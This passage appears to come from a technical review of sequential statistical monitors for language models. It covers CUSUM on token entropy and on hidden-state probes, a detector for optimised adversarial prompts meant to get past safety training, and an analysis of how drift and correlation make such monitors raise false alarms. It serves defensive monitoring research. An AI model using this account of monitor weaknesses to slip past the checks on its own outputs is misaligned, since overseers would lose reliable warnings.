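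On average over three models and three sets of mathematics and science questions, the method reduced accuracy from 64.3 per cent without early stopping to 63.1 per cent, and the models wrote about 10 per cent fewer tokens. Another method, which stops at the first sufficiently confident step, reduced tokens by 9 per cent but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. This suggests that accumulating evidence helps, but the two methods also measure confidence differently, so a single-step threshold on the same entropy would be a cleaner comparison.

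Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use a similar statistic to detect text that an attacker has optimised to get past a chatbot's safety training. They estimate the model's usual next-token entropy from the fixed system prompt and add up deviations from it over the user's message. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for the average improbability of the whole message. They chose the harmless messages to make that simpler measure uninformative, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two would compare on ordinary traffic. The method also relies on harmless messages having about the same entropy as the system prompt, which may not hold for an unusual subject or language.

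### Detectors that read hidden states

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations from the hidden state (the residual stream vector) at each token. A language model with web search supplied the labels. The probe runs while the model writes and flags any token whose score exceeds a threshold, without accumulating evidence across tokens.

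A linear probe for detecting invented entities in long answers by Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.87. Training small adjustments to the model together with the probe raised this to 0.90. The adjusted version found 72 per cent of the invented entities while flagging 10 per cent of the genuine ones. If those errors were independent, an answer with 30 genuine entities would have about three false alarms on average and a 96 per cent chance of at least one. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production, partly because reducing hallucinations meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers.

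Such a probe could supply the increments for CUSUM. If its probabilities are well calibrated, its log-odds minus the log-odds of the average token are exactly the log-likelihood ratio z(t). Nobody seems to have published detection delays and false-alarm times for CUSUM on a language model's hidden states. CUSUM may not help much with single invented names, since the error is over within a few tokens, but it is more promising for long passages of bad reasoning.

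*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) looks for the first wrong step in a reasoning trace. It averages the hidden states within each step and measures how far and how abruptly this average moves from step to step. Its "teacher" detector reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.985 on four benchmarks, but it requires labels for the correct steps, because it measures each step's distance from the mean of the correct steps in the same trace. The correct steps contribute to that mean, so they would lie closer to it than the other steps even in random data. With five correct steps and 16 independent dimensions, distance from the mean would separate the two groups of random vectors with an AUROC of about 0.79. Slow drift in the hidden states would increase the separation, because the steps after the first error come later in the trace. One could measure both effects by labelling a random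 step of a correct trace as the first error.

A student network learns to imitate the teacher from the hidden states alone. It reads the whole trace in both directions, so Alvarez and Baheri call it "post-hoc rather than online". On ProcessBench, a set of annotated mathematical solutions, it located the first error in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for a threshold on token entropy. It scored 79 to 97 per cent on the other three benchmarks. When they trained it on one language model and tested it on another, its AUROC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59.

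Hidden states may also add little information beyond the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the available output signals into one strong baseline. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. However, they scored whole responses, so hidden states could still give an earlier warning.

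The method in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a running monitor. After each reasoning step, one probe estimates whether that step contains an error, and another whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Both use only the text up to that point. The step-level probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last third, while the share of wrong steps it caught at a fixed threshold rose from about a third to over 80 per cent.

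The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that the false-alarm rate rose too. The probe flagged between 2 and 6 per cent of correct steps early on (the early figures don't quite agree with one another) and about a third near the end. A step's position may not be the cause, since many late steps follow an earlier error. Comparing early and late steps from error-free traces would show how much of the change is drift in normal reasoning.

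### How drift and correlation cause false alarms

CUSUM adds up small errors in the baseline, so it is more sensitive to drift than a test of single tokens. Suppose normal values are Gaussian with variance 1, and an analyst sets CUSUM to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The increment is then x − 0.5, and a threshold of 9.2 should guarantee at least 10,000 tokens between false alarms. The table shows the mean time to false alarm if these assumptions fail, calculated by treating the sum as Brownian motion.

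| Normal values | Mean time to false alarm (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Independent, with the assumed mean | about 20,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, falling by half with each further token | about 100 |
| Independent, mean drifts up by 0.5 | about 85 |
| Independent, mean drifts up by 1 | about 16 |

With a drift of 0.5, the increments average zero, so the sum no longer tends to fall. With correlated values, the increments still average −0.5, but high values come in runs, and a run can carry the sum over the threshold.

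Itkin's recurrent score has a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens. The formula for independent increments predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, and the standard correction for correlated data predicts about 126, but the observed delay is 11.5. Itkin explains that neither formula applies because the alarm comes well within the roughly 22 tokens over which the score stays correlated.

Xu and colleagues argue that correlation between reasoning steps does little harm, citing a proof that CUSUM-type methods still find a shift in the mean of correlated data. But a method can find the shift reliably without having at least e^h steps between false alarms. The proof also holds only if fluctuations don't add up too quickly over time. They say the entropy data meet this condition because the drop is large compared with the fluctuations, but the size of the drop doesn't show how quickly the fluctuations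 add up.

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using whole texts. An analyst runs the detector on trusted texts, records the highest score in each, and uses one of the highest of these scores as the threshold. Correlation within a text then does not invalidate the threshold, as long as the texts are independent of one another and similar to those the monitor will process. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses a ranking rule of this kind for activation monitors, and sets no threshold when there are too few trusted examples. To be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of normal texts cause an alarm, an analyst who uses the highest score as the threshold needs 299 trusted texts.

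This controls false alarms but doesn't make better use of the evidence. Another option is to model the dependence. *E-valuator* (2025) tests the whole sequence of scores a verifier has given an AI agent's steps so far, without assuming the scores are independent. The scores need not come from activations.

### Testing prediction errors

The standard remedy in signal processing is to predict each value from the earlier ones and test the prediction errors. Suppose normal activations follow

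x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + e(t)

where the errors e(t) are independent. Running CUSUM on e(t) = x(t) − ρ x(t−1) restores the guarantee on false alarms. The prediction also follows slow drift, so a gradual change in the normal level produces only small errors.

Using prediction errors weakens the signal of a change. If a change adds δ to every activation from some token onwards, the first error rises by δ, but later errors rise by only (1 − ρ)δ because the prediction adapts to the new level. For ρ = 0.94 and a shift of one standard deviation, the first error rises by 2.9 of its own standard deviations and each later one by 0.18. Each later token therefore supplies about 0.016 nats of evidence. Treating the raw values as independent would give 0.5 nats, about 32 times too much. A detector that misses the jump at the onset will need many more tokens to detect the change.

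For activations, the prediction may use only earlier tokens. This rules out the predicted part in Temporal Feature Analysis, which also uses the current activation. The analyst also has to divide each error by its expected size, which can vary with position and kind of text. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim more generally as detecting a change in the distribution of each value given the past.

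Wilson and Akrout (2026) report the closest published trial, in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*. They pass a finished response through a separate embedding model to get one vector per token, then reduce each vector to 500 numbers. They fit one linear model to predict the next vector in factual responses and another for hallucinated ones. They then label a sentence or whole response as factual or hallucinated according to which model has the smaller total error, subject to an adjustable threshold.

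If the errors were Gaussian with the same known variance, the difference between the two squared errors at each token would be proportional to z(t), so the method could easily become a CUSUM. Wilson and Akrout don't use it that way. Their vectors also come from an embedding model, not from the model that wrote the text. At least two of the five embedding models they tested read in both directions, so those models' vectors depend on later tokens and couldn't support a live alarm.

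Two other papers apply related mathematics to a model's hidden states. *HD-NDEs* (2025) fits differential equations to their path from token to token to classify responses as true or false. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) proposes comparing the model's predicted probabilities with the token that actually appears, and using the difference to correct the activations. Neither method flags a change in the errors.

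Nobody seems to have run a sequential test on the errors from predicting a language model's activations. A researcher could fit the predictor on trusted text and check on new text that the errors have little autocorrelation left. They could then compare CUSUM on these errors with CUSUM on ordinary probe scores, setting the thresholds so that both detectors raise false alarms on the same share of normal texts.
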